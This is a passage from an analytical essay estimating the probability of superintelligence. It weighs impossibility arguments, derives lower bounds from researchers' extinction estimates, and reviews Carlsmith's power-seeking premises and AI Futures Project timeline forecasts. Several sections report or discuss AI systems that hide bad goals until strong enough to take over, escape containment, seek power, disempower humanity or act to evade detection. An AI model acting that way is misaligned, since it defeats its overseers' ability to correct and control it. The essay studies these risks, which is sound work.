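Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that this conclusion doesn't follow from the proof, which shows that some data are too hard to learn from but not that human behaviour is among them. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data a computer could generate efficiently, including data designed to be unlearnable. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is a particular kind of data with a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

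Guerzhoy illustrated the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks had been doing since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

The 2012 networks succeeded partly because their design suited images. Guerzhoy calls this an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. No design suits all possible data, but developers need only one that suits the data they have. He also considers whether finding parts of human behaviour that no machine could learn would repair the proof. People can encrypt messages, for example, and a machine without the secret key can't predict the result. But neither could another person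 without the key, so this failure wouldn't be evidence about intelligence.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the claim that the paper proved human-like AI infeasible. He added that he hadn't proved the opposite. Human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the theorem's worst cases, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

A repaired proof would still apply only to machines trained on examples of human behaviour to behave like people. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, with no requirement that its moves resemble human ones. A superintelligence could also differ from people in most of its choices and still achieve far more than they do.

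### Room above human intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith, like van Rooij and colleagues, deny that engineers can build human-level AI. One could also defend a low probability by accepting that human-level AI is possible but claiming that AI could not go far beyond it. Hutter's possible upper limit on intelligence would then have to be just above the human level, which is unlikely given how brains evolved.

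Evolution selected human ancestors for surviving and having children, under tight physical limits. Their brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, using slow neurons. A computer can be the size of a warehouse, and its components switch billions of times a second. Bostrom also pointed out that the first species able to build a technological civilisation would probably be only just intelligent enough to do it, since it would start as soon as it could.

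In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson accepted part of this argument but doubted that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Computer science provides a possible parallel. Very simple computing devices can't solve some problems that more powerful ones can, but above a certain threshold every general-purpose computer can simulate every other, given enough time and memory. If minds work the same way, people may already be above the threshold. A superintelligence would then think faster than people, but they could eventually follow every kind of thought it had.

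Even so, Aaronson agreed that someone who thought ten thousand times faster than other people would be impressive. Such a person would have at least what Bostrom calls "weak superintelligence", so a limit on the kinds of thought that are possible doesn't justify a low probability for superintelligence in general.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, was confident that no machine would ever break the laws of physics or compute something that no ordinary computer could compute even with unlimited time. As far as anyone knows, both limits also apply to human brains. Neither rules out machines that are much faster, larger and better at reasoning than brains.

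The argument from evolution supports a fairly high probability for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, provided that self-improvement or human engineering doesn't run into diminishing returns first. It doesn't show that people will reach human-level AI. Someone who agrees with Landgrebe and Smith could accept that much greater intelligence is physically possible and still think that no computer will ever have it.

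### Aaronson's "centuries or millennia"

Scott Aaronson gave a low estimate in 2008 because he thought superhuman AI was probably very far away, though he knew of no principle that ruled it out. His *The Singularity Is Far* responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that people would transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" away, with possible surprises along the way.

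His most important reason came from his work on computational complexity. Researchers in that field can state a problem clearly and still have no idea how to solve it, and he had learned to look for easier questions that they would need to answer first. AI seemed to have many such questions. He had also worked on AI as a student, including on a team of football-playing robots, and concluded that the field was making progress but had a long way to go. He saw nothing in the history of science to suggest that a field must be either failing or about to achieve its ultimate goal.

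Another of Aaronson's reasons was the Doomsday argument, which resembles Pereira's. If most people who ever live do so shortly before their civilisation collapses, then someone alive today should not be surprised to find a collapse approaching. Aaronson treated this as "a certain check" on optimism, not as proof. He also thought enough people were already working on the Singularity, which explains how he chose to spend his time but doesn't affect the probability.

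His guess was less extreme than it sounds. Suppose human-level AI has a constant chance of arriving each year, and an even chance of arriving within 500 years. The chance that it arrives within a century is 1 − 0.5^(100/500), or about 13 percent. If it takes 1,000 years to reach an even chance, the chance within a century is about 7 percent, and it falls to 1 percent only if reaching an even chance takes nearly 7,000 years. So a person who expects AI to take centuries, or even a millennium, can't dismiss the chance that it arrives within 100 years.

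Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was difficult and far off. He argued that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were about five years away.

Aaronson once told Yudkowsky on a podcast that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", and that for all he knew, superhuman AI might take thousands of years. By 2023 he had changed his mind. In a blog post that March, he wrote that events had already proved many AI "naysayers" wrong. That December, he wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong not to take more seriously the prospect that AI would start to transform civilisation within a decade.

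Aaronson withdrew only some of his earlier claims. He said Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, whereas most of the progress had come from making neural networks larger. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have let him predict this. He also said it was still unclear where AI was heading and whether language models would soon plateau.

He regretted using his ignorance to demand evidence only from people who expected dramatic change, while in practice assuming that things would stay much the same. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose someone is uncertain about the exponent, and thinks superhuman AI is equally likely to take 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years, or 1,000 to 10,000 years. They should give it a one-in-three chance of arriving within a century, so "thousands of years" is a poor summary of their view, even though it is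 one of the possibilities.

Aaronson changed his mind about how soon AI would become powerful. That is evidence against confident predictions that it will take a long time, but he doesn't claim in his 2023 essay that superintelligence is near, and the progress he described could still stop before reaching it.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

As with Penrose's argument, even someone who finds an impossibility argument convincing has to allow for a mistake in it. If c is their confidence in the argument, their probability for superintelligence should be

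c × (probability if the argument is right) + (1 − c) × (probability if it is wrong).

Nielsen's limits put the probability of superintelligence at no more than 81 percent. If an argument would prove superintelligence impossible, and c is the probability that the argument is correct, the new upper bound is 0.81 × (1 − c), because the case where the argument is correct contributes zero.

| Confidence in the argument | New upper bound |
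|---|---|
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

An optimist would therefore have to be almost 99 percent sure of an impossibility argument to put their estimate below 1 percent. The history of such arguments doesn't support that much confidence. Fox notes that prominent computer scientists said no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, and that machines later did both. This record is a little unfair to sceptics, because people remember the refuted claims best. But Misha Belkin, commenting on *On being wrong about AI*, recalled that around 2010 researchers thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested the progress of the following years should have been impossible.

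Giving Landgrebe and Smith's argument a 10 percent chance of being right seems generous, because its central premise is unproven. Doing so lowers the upper bound from 81 to 73 percent.

The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues may well be correct, but it is less clear that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the theorem's worst cases. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is, and that superintelligence would even then have a 30 percent chance of arriving by another route. If their upper bound is otherwise 81 percent, their overall upper bound is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.81, or about 78 percent.

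Pereira's argument counts only against superintelligences that would dominate conscious experience, so the calculation is slightly different. Suppose an optimist gives superintelligence an 81 percent chance and thinks there is an even chance that it would dominate in this way. The sampling rule makes the cases where it dominates, which are half of the 81 percent, extremely improbable. Removing them leaves 40.5 percent for superintelligence and 19 percent for its absence, so the probability of superintelligence becomes 40.5 / (40.5 + 19), or 68 percent. This assumes that the optimist is certain of the rule and treats Earth as typical. With 30 percent confidence in the rule, the bound is 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.81, or about 77 percent.

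Applying all three discounts in turn gives an upper bound of about 66 percent. This probably exaggerates their effect, because Nielsen chose 0.9 instead of 0.99 for human-level AI partly to allow for unknown obstacles, which would include an undiscovered reason why computers can't think.

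## Lower bounds implied by estimates of catastrophe

In 2026 several AI researchers publicly estimated the chance that superintelligence, or AI in general, would kill everyone. They meant these estimates as warnings rather than forecasts of whether anyone would build superintelligence. But a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction caused by superintelligence is also a lower bound on their probability that superintelligence will be built, because it must exist to cause extinction.

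This lower bound, or floor, may be far below the person's actual estimate. By the chain rule,

P(extinction caused by superintelligence) = P(extinction | superintelligence) × P(superintelligence).

Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to extinction caused by superintelligence before 2050. If they think superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, their probability of superintelligence by then is also 30 percent. If they think there is an even chance that it would, their probability is 60 percent. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years but trusts engineers to make it safe might give extinction only a 0.1 percent chance. The implied lower bound would then be 0.1 percent, far below their actual probability of superintelligence.

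Someone who accepts Nielsen's most sceptical estimate, a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within a century, can't consistently put the chance of extinction caused by superintelligence at 10 percent over the same period. They could resolve the inconsistency by raising the first estimate or lowering the second, and logic alone isn't enough to choose between them.

### Researchers' statements in 2026

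Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He considered the risk from existing chatbots low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. His estimate therefore implies a probability of roughly 10 percent or more for superintelligence by 2036.

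Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was an 8 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, which is lower than Hubinger's figure for extinction alone. The two estimates are compatible only if superintelligence could arrive without meeting Davidson's definition of AGI, for instance because it cost too much to run.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He was talking about AI in general. He mentioned beings that "may soon be smarter than us", but he also said that AI could design viruses and carry out cyberattacks, and a system might do either without greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. If Hinton attributed a fifth of the danger to systems short of superintelligence, his estimate would imply at least an 8 percent chance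 of superintelligence.

Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate this probability, and he had earlier told CNN that anyone who tries is "really just making a wild guess". A lower bound implied by such a guess is no more reliable than the guess itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave his previous estimate as 10 to 20 percent, with no date, so it doesn't set a lower bound for any particular year. IBTimes Australia attributed a range of 10 to 25 percent to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but that range is for "civilizational catastrophe", which might not involve superintelligence.

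Max Tegmark, who researches AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a higher figure in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He thought that if people allowed "a completely unfettered race" to build billions of superintelligent robots, the probability that they would lose control in the next few decades was "way above 50%." For a reader who agrees with him and thinks there is a 40 percent chance of such a race, the probability of a race followed by a loss of control is at least 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which gives a lower bound of 20 percent for superintelligence. This bound assumes that people couldn't lose control to less capable systems first.

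Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Their near-certainty is about P(extinction | superintelligence), so it gives no lower bound on the probability of superintelligence itself. A reader who expects governments to ban superintelligence could accept their argument and still put the chance of it being built at 5 percent.

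Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a figure without any such condition. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavred, citing the British *Express*, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, mainly because of actions over the next several years to a decade. This implies that he sees at least about a 50 percent chance of superintelligence arriving at some point.

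The lower bound for the next ten years is less clear. If he meant that more than half of the danger comes from what superintelligence itself will do in that time, he must put the chance that it arrives within about ten years at 25 percent or more. If he meant what the people developing it will do in that time, the deaths could come later, and his figure doesn't set a lower bound for the decade.

In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded in June for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Irving also forecast directly that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but might take 10 to 20. This is a much better guide to his expectations than the floor. If he gave superintelligence a 90 percent chance within 20 years, for example, and all of the danger fell in that period, his 50 percent estimate would imply a 56 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone once it existed.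 That would fit his view that AI companies' plans for controlling it could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### From a range to its midpoint

Irving explained that his 50 percent is the average of a range he had settled on a few years earlier, 10 to 90 percent. He had chosen that range because he was very unsure which models of the problem were right and didn't feel able to be more precise within it. He later decided that taking the average was the honest thing to do.

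An average is the right kind of estimate for a single event, but it can't be calculated from the two ends of a range alone. Irving also said he didn't expect his estimate to fall below 10 percent or rise above 90 before the outcome became clear. Suppose new evidence will eventually move him to one end or the other. His present estimate should equal the average of the estimates he might later hold, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If he expected to lower his estimate on average, he should lower it now.

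If both ends are equally likely, his present figure should be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. If he thinks reassuring evidence is three times as likely as alarming evidence, the figure should be 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. The midpoint is therefore justified when someone has no reason to expect the evidence to favour one end of the range.

Another way to find a midpoint is to use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Probabilities of 10 and 90 percent correspond to odds of 1/9 and 9. The geometric mean of these odds is 1, an even chance, so this method also gives 50 percent.

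The geometric midpoint of the two probabilities is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 30 percent. But Irving's 10 to 90 percent range for everyone dying implies the same range for that not happening, so the geometric method would give 30 percent for both, although the two must add up to 100 percent.

Irving's range is symmetrical around 50 percent, so its ordinary midpoint and the geometric mean of its odds give the same probability. Nielsen's range for superintelligence, 1 to 81 percent, is not symmetrical around 50 percent. Its ordinary midpoint is 41 percent, while the geometric mean of its odds corresponds to about 17 percent. Reducing that range to one number requires a further judgment about which part of it is most plausible.

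Another difficulty is that there are more than two possible outcomes. People might never build superintelligence, they might build it and survive, or they might build it and die. Someone who gave each outcome a range of 10 to 90 percent and took the midpoints would get a total of 150 percent.

Irving avoided this contradiction because he took the midpoint for only one outcome. But if he was mainly unsure whether superintelligence would be safe, his range is for P(extinction | superintelligence), and he still has to multiply its midpoint by the probability of superintelligence. If that probability were 80 percent, the overall probability of extinction would be 40 percent. If he skipped this step, his floor of 50 percent would come entirely from his uncertainty about safety, not from evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence.

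The alignment researcher Jan Leike accepted the same range in a 2023 interview, quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, but did not reduce it to a single number. Only the lower end of a range can serve as a lower bound, so his would be 10 percent if he meant a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Readers who doubt Irving's averaging can use 10 percent for Irving too.

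Bates argued in *Dissolving AI Risk* that people who formally analyse their uncertainty will find low-risk worlds more likely than they had thought. But the average risk can still be much higher than the risk in a typical case, as with the number of civilisations in the Drake equation, and the lower bound has to come from the average.

### Carlsmith's six premises

We can check how loose a lower bound is when the person who estimated the chance of catastrophe also estimated the chance of advanced AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives both estimates. Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, which he defined roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

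He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they could do with more power over people. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and explicitly didn't require them to be superintelligent or even human-level.

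In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, to judge the same premises. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each premise in the table is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
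| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
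| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate for catastrophe implies at least a 5 percent chance of APS systems, but his direct estimate for such systems is 65 percent. A less severe outcome gives a higher lower bound. His first four premises multiply to a 14 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage, which implies at least a 14 percent chance of APS systems. Each further step towards catastrophe reduces the bound, even though his view of when such systems will become feasible stays the same.

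The superforecasters thought APS systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, and catastrophe less likely. When they estimated the overall probability directly, they gave 1 percent, which is higher than the product of their answers but far below the 80 percent they gave the first premise. So a low estimate of catastrophe is not evidence that a forecaster thinks advanced AI is unlikely. Part of the disagreement was over whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith noted is largely a question of ethics. He put the probability that it would be at 95 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 40 percent.

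APS systems are also a poor substitute for superintelligence. Answering a separate question, the superforecasters gave AGI a 40 percent chance by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith pointed out that the answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure the difference justified such a large gap. If superintelligence would count as AGI, these views imply at most a 40 percent chance of superintelligence by 2070.

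Carlsmith's 65 percent is the probability that building an APS system will be possible and affordable by 2070, so it is an upper limit on the probability that anyone builds one by then. He drew on his colleagues' investigations, including Cotra's and Davidson's, so his figure doesn't independently confirm theirs. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but thought a figure below about 10 percent would be "weirdly confident". Nielsen's lower limit for human-level AI was similar, at 10 percent, though Carlsmith allowed only half as much time and chose an easier target.

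He considered his 5 percent estimate unstable. More optimistic or pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. To address the usual objections to multiplying the probabilities of many steps, he also restated the argument as three premises and again got about 5 percent.

He considered the product a lower bound on this kind of catastrophe, because AI systems could take power without every premise being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for this. One of his examples was a dangerous system that doesn't qualify as APS. Such cases raise the estimate of catastrophe but not the lower bound for APS systems, because they can happen without such systems.

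In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of catastrophe to more than 10 percent. This doubled the implied lower bound, but he did not necessarily expect advanced AI sooner. Raising the probability of the first premise from 65 to 100 percent would increase the product only to 7.9 percent, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise or given more weight to catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

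Some reviewers thought Carlsmith's estimate was too low, and others thought it was too high. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought that number "much too low". Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' 1 percent. He was unsure how much to trust their record on such long-term questions, and their written arguments hadn't persuaded him.

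But he also worried that most of the people he often talked to about AI already thought it was dangerous. The public statements of 2026 have a similar problem. IBTimes Australia chose five experts because they had issued warnings, so their lower bounds can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

### Bostrom and Goertzel in one model

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, separated the arrival of superintelligence from the danger it would pose. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how combinations of events can cause a failure. In their tree, superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of six parameters.

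The first two parameters concern whether superintelligence arises. P1 is the probability that an AI able to improve itself into a superintelligence is possible, and P2 is the probability that people create such an AI and it improves itself. P3 is the probability that people or other AI systems fail to contain it. Containment can include stopping the self-improvement early, so P3 also partly concerns whether superintelligence arises. P4 is the probability that people fail to give it safe goals, P5 that it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and P6 that nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

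Baum and colleagues used the model to compare the views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who disagree about matters that affect P3, P4 and P5. Bostrom thinks an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, whereas Goertzel expects a weak AI to reveal bad goals before it learns to hide them. Bostrom thinks giving an AI human values would be very hard, while Goertzel thinks it would be only moderately hard. Bostrom also expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, but Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, which people might find acceptable.

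Baum and colleagues chose numbers to represent each man's position, and then decided how much weight to give it.

| Parameter | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10% |
| P4: people fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 30% |
| P5: it doesn't develop safe goals itself | 0.95 | 0.5 | 90% |

They set the other three parameters to 1 for convenience. Using only Bostrom's numbers, the probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 51 percent. Using only Goertzel's, it is 10 percent. Combining the two with their own weights gives 25 percent, and combining them with equal weights gives 26 percent.

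The equal-weight calculation treats the three disputes as separate, so Bostrom could be right about one and Goertzel about another. If instead one of them were right about all three, with equal odds for each man, the probability would be the average of 51 and 10 percent, or about 31 percent.

The 10 percent weight on Bostrom's view of containment partly reflects the AI of 2017, which was far from able to deceive people with a complicated set of lies. By 2026, CBS News was describing AI agents that acted in ways that appeared designed to evade detection. But giving Bostrom's view a weight of 90 percent would raise the result only from 25 to 29 percent, because the two men's numbers for P3 are close.

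None of these results can set a lower bound on the probability of superintelligence. Baum and colleagues assumed that P1 and P2 were both 1, so it would be circular to infer from their 25 percent figure that superintelligence is at least 25 percent likely. They acknowledged that they hadn't justified this assumption, and thought that P1 was probably close to 1 but P2 was well below 1, so 25 percent was likely too high as an overall estimate. They also said they had chosen their other numbers with little effort, mainly as an illustration, and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

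The model is more useful for showing how little we can infer about someone's expectations from a lower bound. If Bostrom and Goertzel both gave the first two conditions together a 50 percent chance, their overall estimates of catastrophe would be 26 and 5 percent, respectively. Someone who saw only those two figures might think Bostrom was far more confident that superintelligence was coming, even though both men gave it the same probability.

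## Forecasts drawn from measured AI progress

The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, publishes explicit forecasts for superintelligence. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The team bases its forecasts on measurements of what AI systems can already do, rather than starting from the computing power of brains as Cotra did.

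The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the method, which passes through these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, and so automate all AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
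| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

If the best person at some task scores 30 points above the median professional, a superintelligence would have to score 90 points above the median. This threshold is more exact than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", but most jobs have no scale for measuring the gap.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

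The original version of the forecasting model relies on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

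METR measured a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is about 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months. The pace has varied. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

The simplest forecast continues this trend until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. In March 2026 METR evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). At four months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive 28 months after March 2026, in July 2028.

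The next table shows how many months the same calculation gives for other thresholds and doubling times.

| Horizon needed | 3-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 1 working year | 21 | 28 | 49 |
| 3 working years | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| 100 working years | 41 | 54 | 95 |

Counting from March 2026, these dates range from January 2027 to February 2034. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years.

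In April 2026 he lowered his threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. He also cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In the simple calculation, these two changes bring the automated coder forward by 19 months, from 47 months away to 28. His published median moved by about as much, from late 2029 to mid-2028, although his full model includes other factors. METR's data supported the shorter doubling time, but he based the new threshold on how good one model seemed to him.

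### Reliability and the limit of METR's tasks

Kokotajlo applies his threshold to the 80 percent horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five, because a programmer who failed at half of their assignments would soon lose the job. If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 3.2 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours then takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months instead of 28.

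Higher standards shorten the horizon much further. A logistic (S-shaped) curve through those two points puts the 90 percent horizon at about 75 minutes and the 99 percent horizon at under five minutes.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AI systems completed software projects that would have taken people months or years. The results of these projects were easy to check, which lets a system keep correcting its own mistakes. It can't do that when it has no easy way to tell whether the work is right. The demonstrations are therefore strong evidence that AI can do a lot of programming, but weaker evidence that a company could dismiss all its programmers.

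METR's tasks have also become too short for the best models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was 32 hours, the calculation needs one fewer doubling and the date moves four months earlier. A more serious problem is that forecasters can no longer check whether the trend is continuing.

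In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because creating longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more. He also noted that METR tended to use more skilled people for the longer tasks, and that its curve-fitting can give a model a shorter horizon after it improves at some tasks. He guessed that neither flaw made a huge difference.

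### Whether the doublings speed up

An AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland therefore conclude that the doublings must eventually get faster. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months, compared with 28 at a constant pace, and all future doublings together take 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer than the one before, seven take 38 months.

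The full model is very sensitive to this assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the one parameter controlling the assumption can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's author suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's right value.

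This seems to be the most damaging criticism of the original method. The parameter describes how horizons will behave at lengths that nobody has measured, and the data so far fit several values. In December 2025 Kokotajlo was inclined to doubt that the faster growth since 2024 showed the doublings were already speeding up. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and he thought it more likely that companies had caused this by spending much more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. They could not keep increasing that spending at the same rate.

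The full model also allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI systems speeding up AI research before they can automate it. The authors run it many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a probability distribution over dates. Some inputs come from data, but the authors acknowledge that the rest are intuitive guesses.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

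An AI company with automated coders could set up experiments much faster, but someone would still have to decide which ones to run. In the model, skill at choosing experiments is called research taste. As coding speeds up, computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck, so further progress depends increasingly on research taste.

It is as uncertain here as in Eth and Davidson's work whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating. With Lifland's inputs, better research taste alone would make each doubling faster than the last in 38 percent of simulations. Superintelligence can still arrive in the rest, because companies in the model keep adding computing power. In some simulations, superintelligence follows the superhuman AI researcher within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

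Lifland's model gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder, and a 43 percent chance within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI systems that speed up chip production and the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for this stage than for the arrival of the automated coder. He thought 2026 would bring little evidence about it either way.

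In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027, a 50 percent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2085. The last date is 53 years after the median, so he was far from certain that the trend would continue.

These figures imply that his probability of superintelligence by mid-2035 is at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, because the automated coder has a 50 percent chance of arriving by mid-2032 and superintelligence then has a 60 percent chance of following within three years. The true figure is higher, because the automated coder could also arrive in 2033 and superintelligence a year later. The calculation assumes that the 60 percent applies equally whether the coder arrives early or late. In the model, an early automated coder tends to be followed by faster progress, which would also raise the result.

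In April 2026 Lifland moved his median forecast for the automated coder to mid-2030. If the other figure stayed the same, he would have to give superintelligence at least a 30 percent chance of arriving by mid-2033, far above the 1 percent that Nielsen allowed a sceptic for a century.

The April update also brought forward the medians for top-expert-dominating AI by about a year and a half, to about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. On 30 September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He described this automation as the companies' route to superintelligence, so his median for superintelligence itself should be later.

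### Coding uplift and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The authors prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

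The threshold is less of a guess for uplift than for time horizons, but people disagree about the current uplift. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. This may be too high, since an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Combined with Kokotajlo's other estimates, an uplift of 4 today puts the automated coder 13 months away, while 1.04 puts it 44 months away.

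The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, but nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AI that could replace every programmer. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him basically the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight. He chose the inputs for all three methods, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. The three trends also have a common cause. Better models complete longer tasks, help programmers more and earn more money, so all three forecasts would be wrong if progress stalled.

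Brendan Halstead thought his own version of the model was overconfident. It gave the automated coder a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90 percent chance by January 2035. He lowered these to 60 and 80 percent, partly because he thought trustworthiness might improve more slowly than technical skill and limit the uplift.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

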